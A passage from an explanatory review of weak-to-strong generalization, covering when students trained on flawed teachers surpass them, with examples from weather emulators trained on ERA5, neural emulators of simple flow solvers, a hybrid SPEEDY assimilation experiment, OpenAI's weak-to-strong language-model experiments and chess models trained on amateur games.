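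The student starts at zero and learns different patterns in the teacher's output at different speeds. After training time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of a pattern with learning speed ψ. Suppose the truth is a single pattern of size 1 with ψ = 1, and the teacher adds a spurious pattern of size 0.5 with ψ = 0.01, so its squared error is 0.25. At t = 5, the student has learned more than 99% of the true pattern and about 5% of the spurious one, and its squared error is about 0.0006. By t = 500, it has learned more than 99% of the spurious pattern too, and its squared error has risen to nearly 0.25.

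In this example the teacher has the true pattern exactly right. A teacher that is a narrow network, however, underestimates the pattern even after the best possible training. If the truth has size 1 and this teacher's squared error is L, its output contains a share 1 − L of the true pattern. The missing share contributes L² to the error, and spurious patterns contribute the other L − L². For L = 0.01, these parts are 0.0001 and 0.0099. Stopping the student's training early can filter out the spurious patterns, but a student that starts at zero never makes a pattern larger than it is in the teacher's output. The student's error therefore cannot fall below L², the square of the teacher's error.

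Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error can shrink as L² for linear networks and at least as fast as L^1.49 for networks with ReLU units, a common type whose output is zero for negative inputs. They also prove a general lower limit of three quarters of L². This limit does not cover students that start from pretrained weights, which may already contain the true pattern. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) raises the exponent for ReLU networks to 2. The result assumes that the random features behave statistically like Gaussian ones and that the truth consists of patterns of a single degree of complexity. The paper's simulations support the first assumption. If the truth mixes simple and complex patterns, there may be no stopping time that suits them all, and the gain can be smaller.

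In these networks, the teacher's only flaw is that it is too narrow. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, study noise that the teacher picks up in its own training. They use linear regression in which each model is trained on every example once, and the student again acts as a filter, damping noise in directions that it learns slowly. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that if most of a teacher's error is variance, a suitable student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as data and model size grow. The student can reach the best possible rate even in some cases where the teacher's variance does not shrink.

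A weather emulator meets the assumptions of these theorems only loosely. All of its layers change during training, and ERA5's errors come from sparse instruments and faulty physics, not from a narrow network. Filtering could still occur, since training stops long before the emulator matches every target, and it would help with irregular, small-scale errors. But a network probably learns broad, persistent errors early, such as the cold bias in the lower stratosphere. The HourGlass network learned even the artificial jumps between ERA5's assimilation windows, so its training did not stop early enough to filter them out.

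The lower limit of roughly L² applies to squared error, and classification can behave very differently. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) considers a teacher whose labels are barely better than random guesses. Depending on the conditions, the student either classifies new cases successfully or guesses at random. A faint signal can be enough for a classifier, as with the randomly labelled digits, but an emulator also has to get the size of a temperature change right.

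### Correcting labels and then losing the correction

The student in the random-feature networks starts with a fixed set of features, but the student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) has to learn its features from the teacher's labels. The task is to sort artificial images into two classes. Each image has three patches, two with signals of the class and one with noise. Some signals are easy and some are hard. A hard signal can appear with a positive or a negative sign, and both indicate the same class. The teacher is a linear network, which responds in opposite ways to a signal and its negative, so it is right half the time on images with only hard signals. If these make up 10% of all images, the teacher mislabels at least 5% of all images. The student is a two-layer ReLU network, which can learn to recognise both signs.

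Many images contain both an easy and a hard signal. The teacher labels these images correctly because of the easy signal, and the student can learn from these labels what the hard signal means. The student then correctly classifies images with only the hard signal, even where the teacher's label is wrong. Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, the student reaches almost zero test error while still disagreeing with a substantial share of its training labels. In their experiments, training the student further until it fitted every label raised its test error almost to the teacher's. With scarce data, the student memorises noise and fits all the labels, and whether this is harmful depends on how many examples it has.

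The proof requires images with both kinds of signal to be much more common than images with only hard signals. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a more general condition, which is that the teacher's mistakes must be hard for the student to fit without making errors elsewhere. They argue that their version of this condition can be checked on a finite dataset.

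An emulator might similarly learn how storms develop over well-observed Europe and apply the same rules over a sparsely observed ocean, where ERA5 is less reliable. This works only if the ocean's errors are hard to fit separately. But each grid point stays in the same place, so the network can learn a regional error without getting anything wrong elsewhere. Errors that move around are harder to fit this way. Long training is less likely to remove the correction, because current emulators have too few weights to reproduce every target.

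### A student with the same capacity as its teacher

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask whether a student needs any advantage over its teacher. Both models are linear, with p coefficients. Each fits its labels exactly, without early stopping, using the smallest coefficients that do so. The teacher sees fewer than p noisy labels, and the student sees m labels from the teacher.

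If m is at least p, the labels determine all the coefficients and the student is identical to the teacher. With fewer labels, the student learns the teacher's function only along m directions and sets the rest to zero, which discards some signal and some error. The student improves on the teacher if it discards more error than signal. Whether it does depends on how the inputs vary, because the student tends to retain the directions in which they vary most. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student loses signal and error in the same proportion, and there is no gain.

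Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate the thresholds for inputs whose variance in the i-th direction is i^(−α), when p is very large. For α between 1 and 2, the student beats its teacher when the number of labels is a fixed fraction of p, for any fraction below 1. For α between 2 and about 2.4, the fraction must exceed a critical value. With few labels and little noise, the student often does worse than its teacher because it receives too little signal.

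They then give the student more random features than the teacher. Whichever is scarcer, labels or features, now acts as the filter. When labels are scarcer, the student beats the teacher only if there are neither too few nor too many. When features are scarcer, the student needs a minimum number of features, and extra labels help. If the numbers of labels and features both exceed p, the student copies the teacher again.

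A shortage of labels is very unlikely to limit GraphCast. Its training record contains roughly 300,000 target values for every weight, although neighbouring values carry much the same information. If anything does the filtering, it is probably the network's size, and more years of reanalysis should then help. Applying the theorem to GraphCast is an analogy at best, because the theorem assumes linear models, Gaussian inputs and, in the version with random features, a true function that depends only on the directions in which the inputs vary most.

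### Accurate teachers and useful teachers

If a student filters out some of its teacher's errors and inherits others, the most accurate teacher may not be the best one to learn from. The table compares three teachers in the plane, where the truth is at (3, 0) and the student can represent only points on the horizontal axis.

| Teacher | Teacher's squared error | Misfit | Student | Student's squared error |
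|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4.2, 0) | 1.44 | 0 | (4.2, 0) | 1.44 |
| (4, 1) | 2 | 1 | (4, 0) | 1 |
| (3.5, 3) | 9.25 | 9 | (3.5, 0) | 0.25 |

In this example, the least accurate teacher produces the best student, because nearly all of its error is of a kind the student cannot reproduce. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the teacher with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit, which here equals the student's error. Using this rule requires knowing each teacher's error.

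Li and Cai extend the analysis to a linear student trained on a weighted mixture of several teachers' labels. Judged by how far the student's error exceeds the minimum for its class, weighting teachers by accuracy can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting. This happens when one teacher has a large error that the student would filter out and only a small error that it would inherit. Weighting by accuracy nearly excludes this teacher, although the student should rely on it. In a simulated group of teachers with structured errors, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction. Li and Cai leave open how often weighting by accuracy fails in this way with real teachers.

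Emulator developers face the same choice between ERA5, ECMWF's operational analyses and other products as training targets. The product that agrees best with measurements need not be the best teacher, and developers cannot tell from the training data alone which one is. For example, suppose the teacher is at (4, 1) in the plane and the student is at (4, 0). The student is closer to the truth than its teacher if the truth is (3, 0) but much farther away if the truth is (3, 2), and the positions of the teacher and student are the same in both cases. Li and Cai construct a similar pair of cases and prove that, without correct labels, no method of deciding whether the student has improved on its teacher can be right more than half the time in both.

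A limited number of correct labels can be enough to tell whether a student has beaten its teacher. The number needed grows with the variance of the labels' noise and with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many labels. Independent observations of the atmosphere can serve as these labels, with representativeness error adding to their noise. However, Li and Cai show that even noiseless labels can lead to a poor choice between candidate students if those labels rarely fall where the students differ. Most weather stations are on land, so comparing an emulator with them gives little evidence of whether it has improved on ERA5 over the open ocean.

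## Experiments with simulated flows and atmospheres, where a better reference exists

When the teacher is a computer program that solves a known equation, researchers can make as many correct labels as they need by solving it more accurately. They can train a student on a fast but inaccurate solver, then use the accurate solution only in testing, to measure whether the student has surpassed its teacher. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) did this for several simple flow equations. Earlier studies had used networks to improve coarse solvers, but those networks learned from at least some accurate data or from an extra penalty for violating the equation, whereas Koehler and Thuerey's students trained only on the coarse solver's output.

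### The superiority ratio

Each student learns single steps. It receives a state and trains to output the state that the coarse solver produces next. In the test, the student and the coarse solver start from the same state and run on their own output for t steps. The superiority ratio is

ξ(t) = student's error after t steps / coarse solver's error after t steps,

with both errors measured against the accurate solution and averaged over many starting states. A ratio of 0.8 means that the student's error is 20% smaller than that of the solver that trained it.

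The ratio can fall below 1 in two ways. In "state-space superiority", the student handles new kinds of states better than its teacher, and the ratio can be below 1 after a single step. In "autoregressive superiority", the student is no better than its teacher after one step, but its errors build up more slowly over repeated steps.

### A student with two coefficients

The clearest case is the advection equation, which describes a pattern moving at constant speed without changing shape. Any pattern on a periodic grid is a sum of sine waves, and each solver scales the height of each wave and shifts it, independently of the others. An exact solver keeps every height the same and shifts every wave by the correct distance.

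The teacher is an implicit upwind scheme, which finds the new values at all grid points together by solving a system of equations. It remains stable however long the time step is, but it flattens waves and moves them too slowly, short waves most of all. The student is much simpler. Its new value at each point is θ₀ times the old value there plus θ₁ times the old value at the upstream neighbour. For a wave with φ cycles per grid cell, and a pattern that should move C cells per step, one step multiplies the wave by

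- teacher: 1 / (1 + C − C e^(−2πiφ))
- student: θ₀ + θ₁ e^(−2πiφ)
- exact solution: e^(−2πiCφ).

The size of each complex number is the factor by which the height changes, and its angle determines the shift. Matching the teacher on one wavelength fixes both of the student's coefficients. If C is 0.5 and the training wave is 20 cells long, they are θ₀ = 0.511 and θ₁ = 0.466, with the following results for one step:

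| Wavelength | Exact solution | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cells | keeps 100% of height, moves 0.50 cells | 99.9%, 0.50 cells | 97.7%, 0.48 cells |
| 20 cells (training wave) | 100%, 0.50 cells | 96.5%, 0.48 cells | 96.5%, 0.48 cells |
| 5 cells | 100%, 0.50 cells | 70.1%, 0.27 cells | 79.1%, 0.47 cells |

On the 20-cell training wave, the student copies its teacher's errors exactly, so there is no misfit and the misfit bound guarantees no gain. On the five-cell wave, which was not in its training data, the student's error is a little over half the teacher's. On the 100-cell wave, the student is clearly worse than its teacher, because it applies the damping it learned at 20 cells to a wave that the teacher barely damps.

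The gain comes from the form of the student. Its coefficients are both close to 0.5, the values used in the explicit upwind scheme, another standard solver. The student therefore nearly reproduces the explicit scheme, which is better than the implicit one at this time step. When Koehler and Thuerey compared the student with the explicit scheme instead of with its teacher, almost all of the advantage disappeared at time steps for which the explicit scheme is stable. When they used the explicit scheme as the teacher, the student recovered it exactly and the ratio was 1 everywhere.

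The student's advantage after one step may not last, either. Suppose the pattern moves three cells per step and the student trains on a 100-cell wave. After one step on a 20-cell wave, the teacher's wave is 32% too low and the student's is 21% too high, so the student is closer. But the student's excess compounds, and after three steps its wave is 77% too high, while the teacher's is 69% too low. Koehler and Thuerey likewise found that the advantage in wave height disappears sooner when the flow moves more cells per step.

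### Training where the teacher is accurate

The diffusion equation, which describes how heat spreads, gives a similar pattern, with gains at wavelengths shorter than the training wave. For the Poisson equation, which describes fields such as the electric potential around a set of charges, the gains are at longer wavelengths. The coarse teacher in this case is an iterative solver that stops early. After five iterations it has almost converged for a wave five cells long, but for a wave 20 cells long it has reached only 22% of the correct answer. A student with a single coefficient, trained on the five-cell wave, gets the 20-cell wave right to within 1%.

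In all three equations, the student trains on waves that its teacher handles fairly well and improves on the teacher for waves that the teacher handles badly. Koehler and Thuerey tested what happens without this favourable arrangement. They trained the advection student on mixtures of waves and always tested it on mode 5, the wave that fits five times into the domain. The student's error was 0.57 times its teacher's after training on mode 1 alone, 0.81 times with modes 1 to 5, 1.00 times with modes 1 to 7, and 2.3 times with modes 1 to 20. The student has only two coefficients, so fitting the teacher's large errors on short waves makes it less accurate on the others.

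This seriously limits the comparison with weather models. An emulator trains on all of ERA5, including the storms, regions and variables for which ERA5 is least accurate. A developer could leave out the worst data, but would first have to identify it.

### Neural networks on the same equation

Koehler and Thuerey then replaced the two-coefficient student with four kinds of neural network, each with about 30,000 weights. In a ConvNet, each output depends only on nearby grid points. A dilated ResNet is similar but covers a wider area. A Fourier neural operator (FNO) acts on the waves that make up the whole field, and in a transformer, each output can depend on every grid point. The researchers trained all four on 300 single steps of one long wave and repeated each experiment with 12 random seeds.

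When the test used the same kind of wave, nearly every network had a ratio below 1 after some initial steps. This happened even when the teacher was the explicit scheme, which gives the two-coefficient student no gain. Koehler and Thuerey attribute the ratios below 1 to error building up more slowly.

Generalization may be part of the explanation here too. The training pairs contained only the first step of each run. The implicit teacher removes about 2.3% of the wave's height per step, which leaves 31% of the original height after 50 steps. From the second step on, the networks worked on states that differed from their training data. The paper's first author notes in his dissertation, *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026), that researchers often confuse the two kinds of generalization for this reason.

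The networks differed much more when the test included shorter waves, with up to five cycles across the domain. Only the ConvNet improved on its teacher as much as the two-coefficient student had. The FNO and the transformer, both global architectures, generalized poorly to the new waves. Koehler and Thuerey suspect that a network restricted to nearby points cannot fit the solver's large-scale error patterns. A global network can also fit a single long wave equally well with many different rules, since it can predict a point from almost anywhere else on the wave.

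Koehler and Thuerey varied how many cells away the ConvNet could take input from and how many waves the FNO could process. The pattern moved three cells per step, and a ConvNet with a reach of four cells did best, with a ratio of 0.73 after ten steps. With a reach of 11 cells the ratio was 0.82, and with a reach of one the network could not learn the task. The best FNO processed two waves and reached 0.59, compared with 0.88 for the standard version with 12. So a global architecture can beat its teacher if it is small enough. However, every successful network's ratio was 1.0 after the first step and fell below that only later. Koehler and Thuerey present these runs as variants of the test on new waves, but by their own definition this is slower build-up of error.

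### Shocks in the Burgers equation

In the Burgers equation, the speed of the flow depends on the flow itself. Higher parts of a wave move faster and catch up with lower parts, so a smooth wave steepens into a shock. In an implicit solver, the equation for the new state depends on that state, so the solver starts from a guess, solves, and repeats with the improved guess until the answer settles. Koehler and Thuerey's teacher stops after one round, which gives its shocks the wrong speed. The reference solver continues until the remaining error is below a small tolerance.

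The students trained on 500 examples of the first step from a smooth starting state, when a single round is nearly enough. These examples contained no shocks, yet a U-Net, a convolutional network that works at several resolutions at once, moved shocks at nearly the correct speed. The table gives the median superiority ratio over 30 random seeds.

| Student | After 2 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
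|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated ResNet | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| ConvNet | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| U-Net | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| FNO | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Transformer | 1.06 | 1.35 | 1.68 |

The U-Net outperformed its teacher only from the second step to the sixth, and the transformer never did. Köhler's later statement that autoregressive superiority appeared in all tested architectures therefore holds at most for the advection equation. The two networks whose gains lasted longest both have a strictly local design.

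A slightly better teacher removed most of the effect. With two rounds per step, the U-Net's best ratio was 0.97. With three or four rounds, it never beat its teacher, and with four, its error after eight steps was 84% larger than the teacher's. As the teacher's errors shrink, the error the student adds soon exceeds the error it can correct. This matters for ERA5, which is a very accurate teacher for upper-air wind and temperature.

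Koehler and Thuerey say that superiority depends on the equation, the solver's errors, the architecture, the training objective, the error measure and the number of steps, and that the coarse solver has to be sufficiently inaccurate. They also suggest searching deliberately for starting states, error measures and time horizons that bring the ratio below 1. Such a search could help explain the effect, but a ratio below 1 on one chosen test is weak evidence of the student's general accuracy. Neither of the equations on which they tested networks is chaotic. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors grow at a rate set by the system itself, which limits what any student can gain from accumulating errors more slowly.

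### Networks that learn the solver's errors

Koehler and Thuerey cite one study with a contrary result. *What You See is Not What You Get* (Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller, 2024) examines models that use a neural network for one unknown term in an otherwise known equation. Many researchers expect such models to be more trustworthy than a pure neural network because the known part of the equation fixes most of the physics.

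In their first experiment, the network learned the viscous term of the Burgers equation from one simulation, while an ordinary numerical formula handled the term for the flow's own motion. The training simulation used a crude first-order formula for that motion. One model used the same formula, and the other used a much more accurate sixth-order formula. The model with the sixth-order formula did worse, producing false oscillations even on the training case, where the starting wave had a height of 2, and breaking down completely at a height of 13. The model with the first-order formula remained stable, although its error also grew with the height of the wave.

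The crude formula makes a flow smoother than it should be, as if the fluid were more viscous. A model that contains the same formula already has this extra smoothing, so the network only has to supply the real viscosity, whereas in a model with the accurate formula the network has to supply the false smoothing as well. The amount of false smoothing depends on the speed of the flow, so an amount learned at a height of 2 is likely to be wrong at a height of 10.

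Mohan and colleagues found the same pattern in an equation for ocean waves, where a second-order formula that matched the training simulation worked better than a sixth-order one. They also propose calculating how much one step of the trained model magnifies a small disturbance, as a warning sign that needs no test data. For the mismatched Burgers model, this factor rose above 1 partway through the training case, which means errors grow with every step.

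Part of the disagreement with Koehler and Thuerey comes from the choice of reference. Mohan and colleagues scored their models against simulations made with the crude formula, so a model that solved the equation more accurately would have looked worse. That can't explain the oscillations and the breakdown, which would be errors against any reference. Both studies agree that a student with the same form as its teacher reproduces the teacher. Such a student scores well against the teacher's own output, but when both are measured against a finer solver, the ratio of its error to the teacher's is 1.

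The results depend on whether the student can represent its teacher's errors. The two-coefficient student could not represent most of them, so it left them out. The network inside the Burgers equation was flexible enough to represent whatever the fixed part lacked, including the errors. A weather emulator can also learn recurring errors, so it is probably more like the second student.

### What the ratio compares in weather forecasting

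In these experiments, the coarse solver both supplies the training targets and serves as the baseline that the student's forecasts have to beat. Köhler's dissertation separates several such roles and argues that many benchmarks are misleading because one solver serves as teacher, reference and baseline without anyone saying so.

Weather emulators are trained on ERA5 and compared with the IFS. Slower build-up of error can therefore support the claim that an emulator forecasts better than the IFS, but not the claim that its atmospheric states are more accurate than ERA5's, because observations keep correcting ERA5. To study the second claim in a simulation, researchers have to include the assimilation of observations as well.

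### A hybrid atmospheric model with ERA5 as the truth

*Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* treats ERA5 as the true atmosphere. The researchers took its values at 500 fixed locations, about 11% of the grid, at each of eight levels, and added random errors, such as 1 K for temperature. Every six hours, an assimilation system reconstructed the whole state from these simulated observations. Because the true state was known everywhere, the researchers could measure the error of each analysis exactly.

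The physics-based model was SPEEDY, a simplified global model with grid points roughly 300 km apart. The hybrid adds a machine-learning component, a large random network with fixed connections. Training adjusts only the weights that combine SPEEDY's six-hour forecast with the network's state, separately for each of 1,152 small regions.

The researchers compared four versions of the assimilation system over the year 2011:

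- SPEEDY alone provided the background forecasts.
- The hybrid provided them after training on ERA5, which here means training on the truth.
- The hybrid provided them after training on analyses made with SPEEDY from the simulated observations for 1981 to 2009.
- The hybrid provided them after retraining on new analyses for the same years, made with the hybrid from the third version.

The third version tests a student trained on flawed targets. The comparison is fair because the student and its teacher assimilate the same observations in the test year. The table shows how the average error of the analyses changed compared with SPEEDY alone. Heights are approximate.

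| Variable and height | Trained on ERA5 | Trained on SPEEDY analyses | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 12 km | −35.3% | −17.9% | −19.9% |
| North–south wind, 12 km | −21.8% | −12.0% | −13.0% |
| Temperature, 5.5 km | −22.7% | −2.8% | −1.5% |
| North–south wind, 5.5 km | −14.3% | −6.7% | −6.4% |
| Temperature, 0.5 km | −46.3% | +2.4% | +13.5% |
| North–south wind, 0.5 km | −32.9% | −1.4% | +1.1% |

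At 12 km, the hybrid trained on flawed analyses kept about half of the improvement in temperature that training on the truth would have given. This was not typical, as more than half of the improvement was kept in only two of the 13 combinations of variable and level that the study reports. The student produced better analyses than its teacher in 11 of the 13, but in five of those the improvement was below 3%.

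At the lowest level, the 46.3% reduction in temperature error became a 2.4% increase. The inherited error in surface pressure, which comes from SPEEDY's simplified terrain, is larger still. The average pressure error was about 17.5 hPa both in SPEEDY's analyses and after training on them, while training on ERA5 reduced it to 1.3 hPa.

The forecast results are more favourable. For every variable except surface pressure, all three hybrids became more accurate than SPEEDY within about a day. After one to three days, the hybrids trained on flawed analyses also beat the one trained on the truth (ERA5). Part of this advantage comes from smoothing, because once forecasts have lost all skill, those that vary less have smaller errors. For wind at 5.5 km, the error levels off at about 9.6 to 9.8 m/s for the hybrids trained on flawed analyses and at 10.5 m/s for the ERA5-trained hybrid. The researchers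 offer a second explanation, that analyses made with SPEEDY may suit a model containing SPEEDY better than ERA5 does. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Alternating assimilation and training

The retrained hybrid follows an older idea, that repeatedly training a model on analyses and using it to make new ones might improve both. Brajard, Carrassi and colleagues (2020) tried this without any physics-based model in *Combining data assimilation and machine learning to emulate a dynamical model*. They used Lorenz 96, a standard chaotic system of 40 variables arranged in a ring. At every time step they observed 20 of the variables, chosen at random, with added noise.

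They first interpolated between observations to fill the gaps and trained a network on the result. They used this network as the forecast model in an assimilation system, which produced complete analyses of all 40 variables. They then trained the network on these analyses, which improved it, and repeated the cycle. In training, they gave less weight to states that the assimilation system marked as uncertain.

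The final network made useful forecasts for up to two Lyapunov times, long enough for small errors to grow about sevenfold. Its skill declined gradually as the researchers increased the observation noise but dropped abruptly when they observed fewer than half the variables. Brajard and colleagues also warn that the cycle is not guaranteed to converge from every starting point.

*Using Data Assimilation to Train a Hybrid Forecast System* (2021) applied the cycle to a hybrid model of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, another standard chaotic system, and retraining brought modest further improvements. In the SPEEDY experiment, the first test with a realistic model of the atmosphere, retraining improved the analyses in four of the 13 combinations and made them worse in nine. The gains were mostly at 12 km, where the first round of training had already helped a good deal.

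Applying Bach's balance between added bias and observations to rounds of retraining shows how the same procedure can help in one place and harm in another. Suppose each round keeps a fraction k of the bias in the previous analyses, because the observations remove the rest, and the student adds a bias s of its own. The bias then changes from round to round as

new bias = k × old bias + s,

and, for k below 1, it settles at s/(1 − k). Let k be 0.5 and the starting bias 1 K. If the student adds 0.1 K, the bias falls to 0.6 K, then to 0.4 K, and eventually to 0.2 K. If the student adds 0.6 K, the bias rises to 1.1 K, then to 1.15 K, and eventually to 1.2 K. Retraining helps only where the student adds less than the observations remove.

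The upper levels resemble the first case. SPEEDY represents the atmosphere near its top poorly, and the observations bring its analyses much closer to the truth. The hybrid can learn much of that correction from the analyses, and its better background forecasts then lead to better targets for the next round. Near the surface, the hybrid performs poorly around the poles and over ice, even when it trains on ERA5. The researchers trace the worst temperature errors to these regions. Retraining amplified these errors, especially the biases.

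Unlike in the simple calculation, the second round damaged the lowest-level temperatures more than the first. Improvements over the southern continents may have hidden some of the first round's damage near the poles. Or the hybrid may magnify the bias near the poles, in which case k is above 1 and every further round would make the analyses worse. Two rounds are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

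The observations probably explain much of the difference from Lorenz 96. Brajard and colleagues chose new locations at every step, so each variable was observed about half of the time, whereas the SPEEDY experiment used the same 500 locations throughout. SPEEDY also introduced persistent biases into the first set of analyses, and the assimilation system treated its background forecasts as unbiased. The researchers suggest estimating the surface-pressure bias during assimilation, or giving the hybrid ERA5's terrain as an input. Either would add information that the flawed analyses lack and that more training rounds cannot create.

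## Experiments with language models and chess models

AI developers steer language models partly by training them on people's ratings of their answers. This may stop working once a model produces output that no person can check, such as a million lines of complicated code. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong experiments to study this problem early, with a small language model standing in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the superhuman AI. All their models were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

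### Three training runs and one score

For each task, Burns and colleagues trained three models:

- The teacher is a small model, fine-tuned on correct labels. It then labels a new set of examples.
- The student is a large model, fine-tuned only on the teacher's labels.
- The ceiling is the same large model, fine-tuned on correct labels. Its score shows what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

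The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling's score − teacher's score).

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student only equals its teacher, 1 if it reaches its ceiling (its score when trained on correct labels), and negative if it does worse than its teacher. In an experiment with images, the teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier that got 56.6% of the test images right. The student was a linear layer on top of DINO, a network that had learned to represent images without any labels. It scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. A higher PGR does not always mean a more accurate student. With a second version of DINO, the student scored 60.7%, but its PGR was 58% because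 its ceiling was 63.7%.

Nobody can calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR) for an emulator trained on ERA5, because the ceiling would be the same emulator trained on the true atmosphere. The hybrid experiment with SPEEDY has a ceiling because it treated ERA5 as the truth. Its PGR for temperature was 51% at 12 km and −5% at 0.5 km.

### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward models

The student outperformed its teacher in almost every combination of models, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

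| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles: find the best move | Near 0 for the weakest teachers, above 40% for some pairs close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling: predict which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

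The poor result for reward modelling is the most worrying for AI safety, because developers use reward models to train chatbots. Further fine-tuning on the text of the conversations, without the ratings, raised the PGR for reward modelling by about 10 to 20 percentage points. For chess, using a series of models of intermediate size, each trained on the labels of the one before, improved the results.

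On the language tasks, the best remedy was an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. In effect, the student trains on a mixture of the teacher's label and its own current answer. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 70% chance of being true, the student's answer is "false", and the two count equally. The student then trains towards (0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.35, which still means "false". If the teacher were certain the statement was true, the target would be 0.5, which favours neither answer. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly harmed the performance of small students, whose own answers are presumably less reliable.

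### How much students copy

If a teacher is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student gives the same answer on 80, the student must share at least 10 of the teacher's 30 mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, so those students were copying some errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. The confidence loss reduced the copying further, and in a few cases the student agreed more with the correct labels than with the labels it had trained on.

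Students with much weaker teachers often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping when the student scored best against the correct labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Stopping when it scored best against the teacher's labels gave only about a third of that gain. A developer who uses ERA5 to decide when to stop training a weather emulator can only use the second method.

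Burns and colleagues then varied the type of error while keeping the teacher's accuracy the same. They gave the student a fixed set of features from a language model and the teacher only some of them, so that the student could imitate the teacher perfectly. The student barely improved on this teacher. When they replaced the teacher's errors with random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the output of a teacher that the student could imitate, the student roughly matched the teacher's accuracy before the noise was added. It removed the random error and kept the systematic error, as we would expect from the average-target calculation for squared error.

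In the most extreme test, every question included the teacher's answer, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The student was as capable as before, but it could now copy the teacher's answer straight from the question.

### Chess models that outplay the people they learned from

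The labels for the chess puzzles all came from a single network, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used many players as teachers. They trained three networks, each with 50 million weights, to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. The networks received no board positions or rules. One trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

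The result depended on the sampling temperature τ, which controls how a model picks a move from its learned probabilities. In the usual method, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the model assigns a good move a probability of 40% and two blunders 30% each. At τ = 1 it plays the good move 40% of the time, at τ = 0.1 about 90%, and at τ = 0.001 practically always.

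At τ = 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at τ = 1, a network that imitates its data perfectly cannot do better than the best player it learned from, assuming that all players face the same positions equally often. Its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. At low temperature, the network plays the most common choice, which amounts to a majority vote. Individual players blunder in different ways, so the vote often favours a good move. In games played by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%, and much of the gain came from a small number of positions.

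The third network did not surpass the 1500-rated players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players make less varied mistakes. They did find less variety among these players' moves, but they could measure variety only in positions that occur often, mostly openings and endgames. A network of this size that is not given the board position may also have trouble playing much above 1500, whatever its data. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond its teachers' abilities.

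### When the teachers share a mistake

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the voting explanation with invented facts. They simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and had random wrong beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it did little better than a single expert.

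If 20 of 100 experts give the right answer and the other 80 are spread over 40 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about two votes and the right one wins easily. But if 30 of the 80 share a misconception and give the same wrong answer, that answer wins by 30 votes to 20. Polling a thousand experts who made errors in the same proportions would only make the wrong result more certain.

For numbers such as temperatures, the average of k teachers takes the place of the vote. If each has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation ρ, the error variance of the average is

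σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If ten teachers are each typically off by 1 K, their average is typically off by 0.32 K when their errors are independent and by 0.74 K when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5. In the second case, averaging infinitely many teachers would still leave an error of 0.71 K. Comparing the teachers with one another doesn't reveal the error they share because, as Li and Cai point out, disagreement shows only how their errors differ.

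Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to surpass its teachers, which can work even when most of them share a misconception. It requires experts to write more often about what they know than about what they don't. Suppose ten specialists know a fact and 90 other people all believe the same falsehood. If everyone writes about it equally often, the falsehood outnumbers the truth 90 to 10. If each specialist writes about it twenty times as often as each of the others, the truth outnumbers the falsehood 200 to 90. Data assimilation also gives more weight to the more accurate source, but it has to estimate each source's accuracy first.

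### Unusual cases and misleading cues

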